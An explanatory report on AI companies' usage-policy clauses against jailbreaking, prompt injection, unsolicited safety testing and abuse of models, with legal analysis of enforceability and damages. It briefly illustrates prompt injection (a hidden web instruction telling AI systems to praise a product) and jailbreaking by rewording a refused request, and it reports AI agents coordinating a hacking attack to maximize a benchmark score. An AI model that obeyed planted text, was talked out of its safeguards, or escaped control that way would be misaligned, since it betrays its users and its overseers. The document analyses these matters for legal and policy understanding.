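# Terms of service that forbid manipulating AI models: deterrence, liability and research

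## What the agreements are and what they are meant to do

Companies offer AI models to the public under contract. Anyone who uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini has, at least in the company's view, accepted its terms of service (some companies write "terms of use"). This agreement sets out what the company provides, what the user may do and how the two will settle disputes. The terms usually point to a usage policy, or acceptable use policy, which lists purposes for which nobody may use the model, such as fraud, malware or harassment. Most entries on the list protect other people, but a few concern the model and its restrictions. These forbid users to persuade the model to ignore its limits or to get around the company's filters. Some companies also forbid users to test the model's safety without being asked or to treat the model with sustained cruelty. This report calls any term of this kind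 an "anti-manipulation clause".

The usage policy is contractually binding because the terms of service incorporate it. Anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the terms, and the company may close the account or go to court (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, 2024). The number of uses prohibited varies widely between developers. For *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 different prohibited uses among them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prohibited 69 at the time, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates prohibited six.

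A usage policy governs what users may do, while the company determines what the model will do through training and filters, and the two don't always match. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that models readily gave medical, financial and legal advice even though their makers' terms prohibited such uses. Conversely, a blocked request does not necessarily violate Anthropic's *Usage Policy*.

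### How users accept the terms, and who counts as a user

Hardly anyone signs these contracts in the ordinary sense. California courts distinguish four ways of accepting terms online, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, a law firm's note on a 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, describes roughly as follows:

- Scrollwrap: the user has to scroll through the whole text to reach an "I agree" button.
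- Clickwrap: the user clicks "I agree" or "I accept", with the terms a link away.
- Sign-in wrap: a notice on the sign-up screen announces that going ahead means accepting the terms. The user does nothing further to accept them.
- Browsewrap: the terms sit behind a link, often at the foot of the page, and the company treats the visit itself as acceptance.

Companies that run the big chatbots may treat sending a message as agreement to their terms. ChatGPT's home page has a notice at the bottom that visitors agree to the terms by messaging the chatbot. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has carried a similar notice on its chat screen, and that its sign-up page has told newcomers they agree "by continuing". The judge classed both Grok screens as sign-in wraps, since a visitor who sends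 no message has agreed to nothing. Whether such a notice binds anyone depends on how visible it is, and the judge found Grok's too faint.

Users likewise accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) by using the service, and they accept later versions the same way. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm the user, but other changes take effect as soon as it posts them. A user who does not accept the new terms must stop using the service.

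Few users will know what they have accepted. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, cite a long line of research showing that consumers don't read terms of service, and their own experience suggests that doing so takes persistence. They had to read 21 documents to cover six AI services. Google's and Microsoft's terms also covered the companies' other products, and the link to the terms of Microsoft's Copilot led to a marketing page instead.

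The rules reach well beyond people chatting in an app. Anthropic's policy applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, and the company spells out whom it has in mind:

- people using its apps;
- developers and businesses that connect their own software to the model through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another;
- customers who get Claude through a cloud provider or reseller;
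- the end users of products that other companies have built on Claude.

OpenAI has one set of terms for individuals and another for businesses and developers, but since October 2025 it has applied a single set of usage policies across its products.

Someone who types a question into a bank's chatbot may be a "user" under the policy of the company that made the model, but have accepted only the bank's terms. Contracts bind only those who enter into them, and Henderson and Lemley stress that terms of service reach only people who actually deal with the AI company. In practice, the company can therefore control what the bank's customer does largely through the bank, whose access it can cut off. It has even less control if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because people can then run the model on their own machines. Twelve of Klyman's 30 developers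 had published the weights of their flagship models. They put their restrictions in a license or in terms of service, but had few ways to see how people then used the models.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and the people who test them

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model or service from producing harmful output. It may be a refusal the company trained into the model, a filter that checks requests or answers, or a limit on who gets access. If the maker of a homework tutor for schools sets it to explain and correct but never to write a pupil's essay, that refusal is a mild safeguard.

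A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce output that its safeguards are designed to prevent. For example, a student might keep rewording a request until an AI tutor writes an essay it had refused to write.

In prompt injection, someone places text in a web page, an email or a document so that a model reading it follows that text instead of the instructions of its user or operator. Suppose a stationery shop hides a line on its website telling any AI system to praise its pencils, and an AI tutor looking up a fact for a pupil ends up recommending them. The pupil is the victim, and the shop may never have accepted any terms from the model's maker. A user agreement that bans prompt injection therefore covers users who try it but has much less force against outsiders.

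Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, to find its flaws. The tutor's maker is red teaming if it tries to coax essays out of the tutor before the school term begins. In computer security, the term referred to a group with permission to play the attacker. In AI, as Longpre and colleagues note, people use it more loosely, and it can cover outsiders who test a released product with or without the company's consent.

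Good-faith research is testing done to find and report flaws, with care to avoid harm. A simple example is a teacher, unconnected to the tutor's maker, who discovers that the tutor can be manipulated, tells the company how it happened and keeps the method from pupils. Longpre and colleagues start from the US Justice Department's 2022 definition, which covers access to a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The tester must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the findings primarily to promote security or safety. Longpre and colleagues extend the definition to testing for any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy would normally forbid users to elicit.

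The teacher and the pupil who wants an essay may type exactly the same words. They differ in their purpose, their care and what they do with the result, all of which are hard to determine from a chat log.

### From reviewing products to watching users

Before rules for users became its main safeguard, OpenAI reviewed the products that developers built on its models. The changelog at the end of its *Usage policies* (2026) records how it stopped. In early 2021 the company was still ruling on whole types of product. One entry clarifies that developers could not build generators of tweets and Instagram posts, and another adds detailed requirements for individual cases. In March 2022 it reorganized the guidelines into an "App Review".

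By the autumn the review had become light. OpenAI's registration form asked for a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes. Developers could launch without waiting for a reply if they followed the policies and sent OpenAI identifiers for their end users. According to the changelog, the wait for approval ended on October 25, 2022. On November 9 OpenAI dropped registration and announced that it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. It believed that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and make it easier for developers to get started, according to an explanation that a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after it dropped registration.

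The change made sense because a developer has a product that a reviewer can inspect before anyone uses it, whereas a person typing into a chatbot has nothing to submit. But it also altered what the rules had to do. A review can stop a bad product before launch, while monitoring can catch misuse only once it has begun. The company then needs a rule in its usage policy that the user has broken.

Companies have since brought back advance checks for some uses. OpenAI's policies, in effect since November 20, 2026, require its review and approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models. Anthropic runs verification programs through which users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. Most other people still get access first and are accountable afterwards for how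 they use it.

### Three jobs for the same clauses

Companies openly say that anti-manipulation clauses are meant to deter misuse and to give the company grounds to cut off or sue a user. Their contracts also place responsibility on the user, though it is mostly critics who describe this as a purpose.

Anthropic says its usage policy is meant to prevent real-world harm. Henderson and Lemley observe that companies rely on such terms especially when they talk to policymakers. When a US agency asked in 2024 about the risks of openly released models, Meta pointed to the acceptable use policy of its Llama 2 model, which prohibits certain high-risk uses. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies that license out a generative system to oblige the licensee, by contract, to keep the system able to mark its output as AI-made. The companies must revoke the license if they learn that the licensee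 has disabled this ability. According to Klyman, corporate users, who fear legal trouble, may well comply with such terms, but the average individual is unlikely to act very differently because of a policy.

The clauses give a company several ways to act against a user. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users it suspects of a violation and to slow, limit, suspend or end their access. OpenAI may suspend or close an account if it determines that the user has breached its terms or usage policies, or if the use could cause risk or harm to anyone. The second ground is broad enough to cover much that no specific rule mentions. Because the rules form part of a contract, a company can also try to enforce them in court.

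The terms hold users responsible for more than jailbreaking. Pandit and colleagues found that all six services made the user solely responsible for both inputs and outputs, but none explained how the user was supposed to control the outputs. They regard this as unworkable because the company chooses the training data, builds the model and adds hidden instructions to each request, while the user can change only the input. The terms for GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding tool, similarly place full responsibility for its suggestions on the user, according to *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026). X has also taken this position outside its contract. Pandit and colleagues report that when people used Grok to make sexual images of children, X said that only users were responsible for Grok's output.

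A clause can do one of these jobs and fail at the others. If a company bans someone who returns that evening under a new name, the clause gave it grounds for the ban but didn't deter the user. Anthropic has a separate rule against getting around a ban, so presumably this happens. A term that no court would enforce might still deter a large firm with cautious lawyers. If the notice on a sign-up page is too hard to notice to create a contract, the company probably can't sue for breach, but it can still close the account because it runs the servers. And a rule that never stopped a jailbreak could still matter in court if an injured user sues and the company replies that the user broke the rule.

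Whatever the clauses are meant to do, they also apply to researchers. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Anthropic forbids intentionally bypassing its guardrails without prior authorization. Neither rule makes an exception for someone who only wants to report a flaw. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of five providers in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* and concluded that independent work on how easily guardrails fail would be prohibited despite its importance. The penalty can also be harsher for a researcher than for a casual rule-breaker because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, a suspension for one safety test can cut off access the researcher needs for other work.

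## What the clauses forbid

OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", and its usage policies define none of these words. Other companies' rules are only slightly longer. Because the rules are so short, a single word can determine what act the company forbids, whether the user has to intend it, whether anyone has to come to harm, who can give permission and what penalty the company names.

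The table below compares four companies' rules as of the start of December 2026. Anthropic's usage policy took effect on November 12 and OpenAI's on November 20. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since December 2024, and the penalties listed for Google come from the policy's help page. xAI, the maker of Grok, now operates as SpaceXSI. Its main rules are in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in effect since August, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) cover account closures.

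| Company | Forbidden act | Must the user intend it? | Must harm follow? | Who can permit it? | Penalty named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bypassing or interfering with restrictions or guardrails | Yes | No | Anthropic, in advance | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension, termination |
| OpenAI | Circumventing safeguards; safety testing that nobody solicited | Not stated | No | OpenAI, case by case, for specific partners | Loss of access or "other penalties"; users can appeal |
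| Google | Producing or sharing content that helps get around safety filters, for example by manipulating the model | Not stated | No | Google, which "may make exceptions" | Notice; after repeated violations, limits on AI products or the whole Google account; users can appeal |
| SpaceXSI | Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, prompt injection; circumventing safeguards | Not stated | No | SpaceXSI, in writing or through its official red team | Suspension or termination, possibly without notice; users can appeal by email |

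A user can break any of these rules without harming anyone. Someone who gets around a model's limits and only reads the answer is in breach just as much as someone who posts it online.

### Anthropic: "without prior authorization"

Anthropic is the only one of the four that makes intention part of the rule. Users may not "intentionally bypass or interfere with" its restrictions or guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic". A person who gets past a filter by accident hasn't broken this rule, but anyone who does so deliberately and without authorization has, whatever they planned to do afterwards, even if it was to report the flaw.

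The clause probably also forbids bypassing a guardrail to get harmless outputs. Anthropic gives instructing the model to produce "harmful outputs", such as by jailbreaking or prompt injection, as one example of bypassing a guardrail, and the word "including" leaves room for others. It is less clear how far the rule covers restrictions set by another company. Suppose the homework tutor that refuses to write essays runs on Claude. A pupil who talks it into writing one has bypassed a restriction, but Anthropic's rule concerns restrictions "established within our products", and the tutor is another company's product.

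Testers must get permission before they look for flaws. Anthropic is more permissive about testing systems it doesn't own. Its section on hacking expressly allows security research on systems that the user owns or has the owner's permission to test, and research within an authorized bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. This exemption applies only to that section. Even if it applied more widely, someone testing Claude would still need permission from Anthropic, which owns it.

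Anthropic also prohibits using its products to get around the guardrails or terms of other platforms. A user who has Claude write jailbreaks for a rival's chatbot therefore breaks Anthropic's policy and probably the rival's too.

### OpenAI: testing that nobody asked for

OpenAI lists its two bans under the heading "Protect people", between a rule about unlicensed professional advice and one about national security. The ban on unsolicited testing is wider than the ban on circumvention in one respect, because it also covers safety tests that don't get past any safeguard. For example, if nobody solicited the test, a tester who sends a model a hundred openly harmful requests and counts the refusals breaks the rule even if the model refuses every request.

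"Unsolicited" is also an odder condition than Anthropic's "prior authorization". A tester can request authorization, but an unsolicited test, read literally, is one that OpenAI did not ask for, which seems to mean that the company has to invite the test first. OpenAI has invited some kinds of testing, for instance through the public Safety Bug Bounty program it launched in March (OpenAI, 2026). It may also exempt specific partners from certain restrictions after reviewing who they are, what they propose, which safeguards would apply and what they commit to. An exemption covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. A test that OpenAI approves at the tester's request presumably no longer counts as unsolicited, though the policies don't say so.

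It is also unclear whether OpenAI's ban on uninvited safety testing protects only its own products. The list governs what people may use OpenAI's services for, so the ban could also cover someone who uses ChatGPT to probe another company's product uninvited. The line between safety testing and ordinary evaluation is equally unclear. OpenAI's section on training other models permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", within the limits of that section. A benchmark that measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests would seem to be both a permitted evaluation and a forbidden safety test.

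Both bans were in OpenAI's policies by October 3, 2025, because a copy printed that day contains them in their present words. They therefore predate the October 29 changelog entry, which records a single set of policies for all products. The changelog mentions neither ban, so it doesn't show when they first appeared. The latest revision did not change them. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists four changes, and none of them concerns testing or circumvention.

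The current text also forbids users from getting around safeguards to extract a model's "protected reasoning", presumably the working that OpenAI hides from users. This second ban on circumvention is in the section on training other models and has a different purpose, which is to prevent copying. OpenAI worries that another company could train a model on its outputs and get the capabilities without the safeguards.

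OpenAI's Terms of Use contain an older ban on bypassing "safety mitigations". SpaceXSI has a close equivalent, which lists safety mitigations alongside rate limits, the caps on how much a user may send in a given time. Next to rate limits, the phrase reads like a rule against tampering with the service. A user could argue that talking a model out of a refusal isn't tampering, because typing messages is what the service is for. "Safeguards" is hardly more precise, but OpenAI uses it in a list of prohibited uses, right after the ban on testing, which makes it harder to argue that conversations with the model fall outside the rule.

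### Google and SpaceXSI: words dropped and added

An earlier version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* banned attempts to override or circumvent safety filters, and banned users from "intentionally" driving the model to act against Google's policies. In December 2024, Google removed the words "attempts" and "intentionally".

Read strictly, the new wording prohibits generating or distributing content that "facilitates" circumvention, which fits a person who publishes a jailbreak better than a person who uses one. But Google's example, manipulating the model to contravene Google's policies, covers the user too. The company probably didn't mean to change anything. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* told users that the rewrite introduced no new policies and left enforcement as it was. Google's help page still lists attempts to circumvent safety protections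 as possible misuse, so a failed jailbreak presumably remains a violation.

Google also says it may make exceptions to its whole policy for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. This is more favorable to researchers than anything in the other three policies, but the decision is Google's, and a researcher can't know in advance what it will be. A wrong guess could have serious consequences, because Google reserves the right to restrict a repeat offender's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email and files.

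xAI tightened its language. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) told users not to circumvent safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team or had the company's "official blessing". It had no separate line on jailbreaking. In the current version, SpaceXSI has replaced the blessing with "official written consent" and added a flat ban on "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection". Adversarial prompting usually means writing inputs designed to make a model fail. The ban comes under the heading "Comply with the law", although the company doesn't identify a law that a cleverly worded prompt would break.

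SpaceXSI's old rule about safeguards has an exception for red teams and written consent, but its new ban on jailbreaking has none. The company's own red team would therefore appear to break the policy by doing its job. No one is likely to enforce the policy that way, but the inconsistency suggests that the company added the ban without checking it against the other rules.

SpaceXSI's written terms also have the harshest penalties of the four. The company may close an account without notice if it decides, at its sole discretion, that the user has breached its terms, and it owes no refund unless the law requires one. People who use Grok inside the social network X are under X's terms instead.

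### A refused question, reworded three times

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how pickpockets take a watch off someone's wrist, and the model refuses. Out of curiosity, the user asks again, saying first that it's for a magic trick, then for a scene in a novel, and finally for self-protection. The model answers the last request.

Under Anthropic's policy, the first message is unlikely to be a problem, because running into a block isn't in itself a violation. The rewordings are harder to judge. If the user really is writing a novel, mentioning it clarifies the request and bypasses nothing, but inventing the novel to get an answer looks like intentionally getting around a restriction. Acting out of curiosity wouldn't excuse this, because the rule doesn't depend on motive.

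Under OpenAI's terms, the user's motive matters. If the user was curious about pickpockets, only the ban on circumvention could apply, and probably only once the last version worked. If the user wanted to see whether the model would keep refusing, the same four messages are a very small unsolicited safety test, even if the model refused every time.

Google would first have to decide whether the answer violates its policies, perhaps as instructions for something illegal. Even then, the user would first get a notice, because Google reserves restrictions for repeated violations. It is unclear whether three rewordings count as one violation or three. SpaceXSI could call everything from the second message onwards adversarial prompting, a term it doesn't define, and close the account without warning.

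These companies seem very unlikely to ban someone over a wristwatch. Rewording a refused question is ordinary, especially when the refusal seems silly. But users can't tell beforehand from the clauses whether it is allowed, so they have to rely on the company's good sense.

### Five providers side by side

The University of Bath study by Davidson and colleagues compared whole sets of terms, so it shows how common rules of this kind are among the other prohibitions. In November 2025 they collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which they chose for their popularity and large user bases. Anthropic's terms were the most comprehensive. They therefore wrote out each of Anthropic's clauses first and checked the other companies' terms against this list, adding any clause that Anthropic lacked. They also grouped the clauses into 15 broad categories, which they drew from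 Anthropic's and OpenAI's own headings. They recorded the following:

| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critical infrastructure | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Computer or network systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Weapons | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Violence or hateful behavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
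| Privacy or identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Child safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful content, such as bullying | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Misinformation | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Democratic processes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Criminal justice, censorship, surveillance | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Fraud and predatory practices | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Platform abuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
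| Sexually explicit content | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Requirements for high-risk uses | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |

Platform abuse is one of only four categories in which all five companies have rules. According to Davidson and colleagues, such rules often cover breaching guardrails, getting around bans and coordinating malicious activity. The companies differ widely in how detailed their rules are. Anthropic has the most extensive terms, followed by OpenAI. Google covers many subjects with only a few specific clauses on each, and DeepSeek, the one Chinese company in the study, has a short and loosely organized list. DeepSeek's "yes" under platform abuse therefore means that it forbids some misuse of its service, but not necessarily that it bans jailbreaking as explicitly as SpaceXSI does.

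The table is a better guide to how companies organize their rules than to what they permit. A dash doesn't mean that a company allows the conduct. In November 2025, as now, Google's policy banned tracking people without their consent and content that facilitates malware, yet Google has dashes under both privacy and computer systems. xAI has a dash under weapons, although it banned the development of bioweapons in its January 2025 policy and still does. The comparison also started from Anthropic's list, so Anthropic was likely to fill every row.

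Davidson and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor xAI had a term specifically about intimate images of adults made without their consent, but both companies now explicitly forbid these images.

### Cruelty toward the model

Unlike the clauses described so far, one that Anthropic announced on October 8, 2026, is there for the model's sake. Since November 12, it has forbidden users to engage in "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule comes last in a list that otherwise covers topics such as self-harm, bullying, gore and animal cruelty. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presented most of that autumn's changes as clarifications of existing rules, but this one was new.

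According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, Anthropic intends the rule only for extreme cases in which users repeatedly act cruelly "with no discernible purpose". It exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction, and model testing and research. Goa (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that a user may therefore swear at Claude for breaking a program or have it write a torture scene.

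The exemption for testing and research appears in Anthropic's announcement, not in the clause. A researcher relying only on the policy would have to argue that the tests weren't "needless", which shouldn't be difficult for a serious study. But the exemption applies only to the cruelty rule. It covers a researcher who insults Claude for hours to see how it reacts, but one who does so to wear down a guardrail needs Anthropic's prior authorization under the other clause.

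Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by letting Claude end the conversation. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, noted that the company had not explicitly mentioned banning users for cruelty. But its general penalties apply to the whole policy, so a persistent offender could in principle lose an account. Claude can end conversations on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*. It presumably could not do so when a developer sends abuse through the API.

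Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in August 2025, before the rule existed. It described this as a last resort, for use after Claude has refused several times and tried to change the subject. Claude is also supposed to stay in the conversation if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others. As Goa reported, Anthropic has not published figures on how often Claude ends conversations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule affects a handful of people or thousands.

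These measures are meant to protect the possible welfare of the models, though Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude can suffer. When it introduced the feature, it called itself "highly uncertain" about the moral status of its models, according to ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being*. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic writes that it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests count morally, but that the question is "live enough to warrant caution". This precautionary argument suits a rule that forbids only pointless cruelty, because users lose nothing of value by following the rule even if Claude has no interests.

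Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, thinks this caution is dangerous. Three weeks before Anthropic announced the rule, he argued in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AI systems are not conscious and that consciousness very probably depends on biology. He thinks an AI that believes it may be conscious and have rights could be impossible to control. He repeated the objection after the rule took effect. When an interviewer asked whether Microsoft would ever take a similar approach, he answered, "No. Not while I'm around," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*.

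Suleyman also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular, because the company trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, and Claude then expresses that uncertainty. This objection seems right about Claude's own testimony. Goa reports that Claude Opus 4.6 put the probability that it is conscious at 15 to 20 percent, but given how the model was trained, its estimate is very little evidence. However, the researcher Kyle Fish arrived at a similar estimate of 15 percent in 2025, and the objection doesn't apply to his estimate unless he relied on what Claude had told people.

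The argument about control mostly concerns training. In the interview, Suleyman objected to telling a model during training that its makers will protect its welfare. A usage policy is addressed to people, and a company could forbid cruelty to its models without mentioning the subject to them. But Anthropic does raise the subject with Claude in its constitution, and a model that can end abusive conversations needs some idea of what counts as abuse. So the objection applies to Anthropic's approach as a whole, but only weakly to the clause in its policy.

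Suleyman cites as evidence a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, told only to maximize their score on a benchmark, passed each other more than 70,000 messages and coordinated a hacking attack. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had unfairly imprisoned them. But as far as he reports, the agents broke out without holding any such belief. The incident shows that agents can be hard to control, but not whether concern for their welfare would make them harder to control.

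## Whether the terms bind users and what a breach is worth

A company can close an account without going to court. To get money from a user who jailbroke its model, or a court order against that user, it has to win a lawsuit, and the obvious claim is breach of contract. The company would have to prove that the user agreed to the terms, that the clause is valid, that the user broke it and that the breach caused a loss. It would also need a remedy worth suing for. Against an ordinary adult subscriber, the company could probably prove everything except the loss.

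### Who has agreed to the terms

Most US courts hold users to a website's terms if the site gave reasonable notice and made the link conspicuous, according to Henderson and Lemley, who think this is far too lenient. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, said that clickwrap binds users, browsewrap doesn't, and sign-in wrap is somewhere in between.

ChatGPT and Grok have both relied on sign-in wraps, the middle category, though the categories can be hard to tell apart. Henderson and Lemley call ChatGPT's notice a sign-in wrap in their text and a browsewrap in a screenshot caption. A company whose notice is too faint, like Grok's, can fix it with larger type or a box to tick. After that, the defect helps only users who never saw the improved notice.

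Minors can often back out of terms they have agreed to. In California, as in most of the US, people under 18 can cancel most contracts until they come of age or shortly afterwards, and English courts won't enforce most contracts against a minor either. But in 2008 a federal court in Virginia held high-school students to the terms of Turnitin, a service that checks essays for plagiarism, because they could not keep the benefits of the contract while rejecting its conditions. A pupil who jailbreaks a homework tutor and hands in the essay it writes might also be held to the tutor's terms.

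Someone who logs in with a stolen password may never have agreed to the terms, which the account holder accepted. A court could still find that the thief agreed by, for example, sending messages beneath a visible notice. The company has less need of a contract in this case, because Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against accessing computers without authorization, to deal with people who break in. Henderson and Lemley expect claims against people who bypass a login to succeed more often than claims about misuse by people with ordinary access.

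### Whether the clause is valid and the user broke it

When a standard contract is ambiguous, US and English courts tend to read it against the company that wrote it. This could help users, because the clauses define so little. The user who reworded a question about pickpockets could argue that a refusal is only the model's first answer, and that asking again doesn't circumvent anything. That argument is plausible for three rewordings, but much less plausible for someone who pasted in a long script from a jailbreaking forum.

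The company can normally tell from its logs what someone typed, but it may not be able to tell who typed it. Anthropic would also have to prove intent, which could matter because, as Henderson and Lemley point out, safeguards are so brittle that people sometimes get past them by accident in normal use.

Consumers in the EU and the UK have a further defense. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms and the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it tilts the contract significantly against them. A ban on jailbreaking would probably pass this test, since it takes little from an ordinary user and the company has a legitimate reason for it. The provisions around the ban are more exposed. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, and among them are terms that:

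- give the company the exclusive right to interpret the contract;
- let the company end the contract and keep money for services it has not yet supplied;
- require a consumer in breach to pay a disproportionately high sum.

SpaceXSI can close an account at its sole discretion, without a refund unless the law requires one, which comes close to the first two. Its terms must also be in plain language, and if a term is ambiguous, the reading that favors the consumer prevails. A company generally can't escape these rules by choosing California law in its terms.

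However, the rules protect only consumers, which in the UK means individuals acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot for fun therefore has more protection than a security researcher who does it as part of their job.

### What a $20 subscriber would owe

Contract damages are meant to compensate the company, not to punish the user. A court bases them on how much better off the company would be if the user had kept the promise. In California, the company can recover only losses whose nature and origin it can clearly establish. If the company has no appreciable loss, it may still get nominal damages, a token sum that recognizes the breach.

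Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and, with 12 days of the month left, talks the model into writing something it had refused to write. The subscriber then does nothing with it. This takes 50 messages, which cost the company two cents each to answer. An employee paid $80 an hour spends half an hour reviewing the log, and the company closes the account. The figures are made up, but different ones wouldn't change the result much.

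| Possible loss | Amount | Could the company recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for 50 messages | $1 | Probably not, because the subscription covered them |
| Half an hour of review | $40 | Doubtful, because the company employs reviewers anyway |
| The remaining 12 days | $8 | The company already has this money and may even have to refund it |
| Future subscriptions | $20 a month | No, because the subscriber could have canceled and the company chose to close the account |
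| Nominal damages | $1, say | Probably |

The company might get $41 if the judge is generous, and otherwise about a dollar. Twenty hours of legal work at $400 an hour would cost $8,000, which in the US the company would normally have to pay itself. It could also ask for an order forbidding further jailbreaks, but it would have to explain why closing the account isn't enough. That would be easier against someone who keeps coming back under new names.

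A company could also try to set the damages for a breach in advance. California voids such terms in consumer contracts unless the actual damage would be impracticable or extremely difficult to calculate. The damage from some jailbreaks may be that hard to calculate, but the sum would still have to be a reasonable estimate, which for this subscriber is close to zero.

Now suppose that the subscriber used the output to cheat a pensioner out of $5,000. The company can't claim that money, because the pensioner lost it. The company can claim more only if the fraud also causes it a loss. If the pensioner sues the company, which spends $30,000 on lawyers and settles for $5,000, the company has lost $35,000 and can argue that the clause was meant to prevent such a loss. An indemnity clause, which requires the user to cover the company's losses from other people's claims, would make that argument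 easier.

The company would still have to prove that the jailbreak caused the loss. Henderson and Lemley use phishing as an example of misuse that safeguards can't reasonably stop, because a fraudulent email can look identical to an innocent one. If the model would have written the email anyway, the jailbreak didn't cause the loss. The company might add $30,000 for 200 hours of engineering to repair the safeguard, but the flaw was there before the subscriber found it, and the subscriber may not be able to pay the $35,000 total. Damage to the company's reputation could cost far more and would be the hardest loss to estimate.

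### Why Henderson and Lemley call the terms a mirage

In their article, Henderson and Lemley consider every legal basis on which a company might enforce its terms and find several obstacles, including damages. To their knowledge, no AI company had gone to court over its rules on responsible use by early 2025, even when it had clear evidence of misuse. They suspect this was partly because the companies' legal case was weak.

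Software companies usually rely on copyright to enforce their terms, since a user who ignores the conditions of a license may be infringing the copyright in the program. AI companies probably can't do this because they probably don't own a copyright in what users receive. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, and it takes the view that when someone merely prompts a model, the model determines the expression. If anyone owns the output, it is more likely the user than the company, and most companies disclaim ownership.

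The weights have a similar problem. They are billions of numbers set by an automated training process, and together they work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Copyright doesn't protect procedures. A company might argue instead that its weights contain a protected collection of training data, but it gathered most of that data automatically from other people's work. The argument would also help the authors who are suing AI companies for copying. Copyright probably protects the code that runs the model, but users can easily replace that code.

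Copyright law can block a contract claim, because contract law is state law and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Most courts ask whether the claim has an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, held in effect that the parties' agreement is that element. Under that reasoning, contract claims almost always survive.

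The Second Circuit in New York takes a stricter view. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics. In 2022 the court held that Genius was trying to control copying, and that only copyright law could give it that right.

Even a claim that passes this test can fail if it obstructs the purposes of copyright law. In 2024, Judge William Alsup in California rejected X's claims against Bright Data, which had scraped and sold public posts from X. X had only a license to its users' posts, and Alsup reasoned that enforcing its terms would have given it a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress enacted.

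According to Henderson and Lemley, Alsup's reasoning most threatens terms that forbid training rival models on a company's outputs. A ban on impersonating real people has a better chance of surviving because it protects privacy rather than controlling copying. They think the reasoning could also endanger some rules on responsible use, but that courts should generally not use it to strike them down. Very specific terms that have little to do with copying are the most likely to survive.

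By that standard, most anti-manipulation clauses look fairly safe from preemption. They govern how a user treats the model, and a user can break them without copying anything. OpenAI's ban on extracting its models' protected reasoning is more vulnerable because it targets copying.

The other legal routes look worse for the companies:

- Hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer don't violate the CFAA merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Some scholars argue that a jailbreak opens a part of the model that was closed to the user. Henderson and Lemley think it a stretch to call this hacking, because the user only asks questions that the model turns out to answer.
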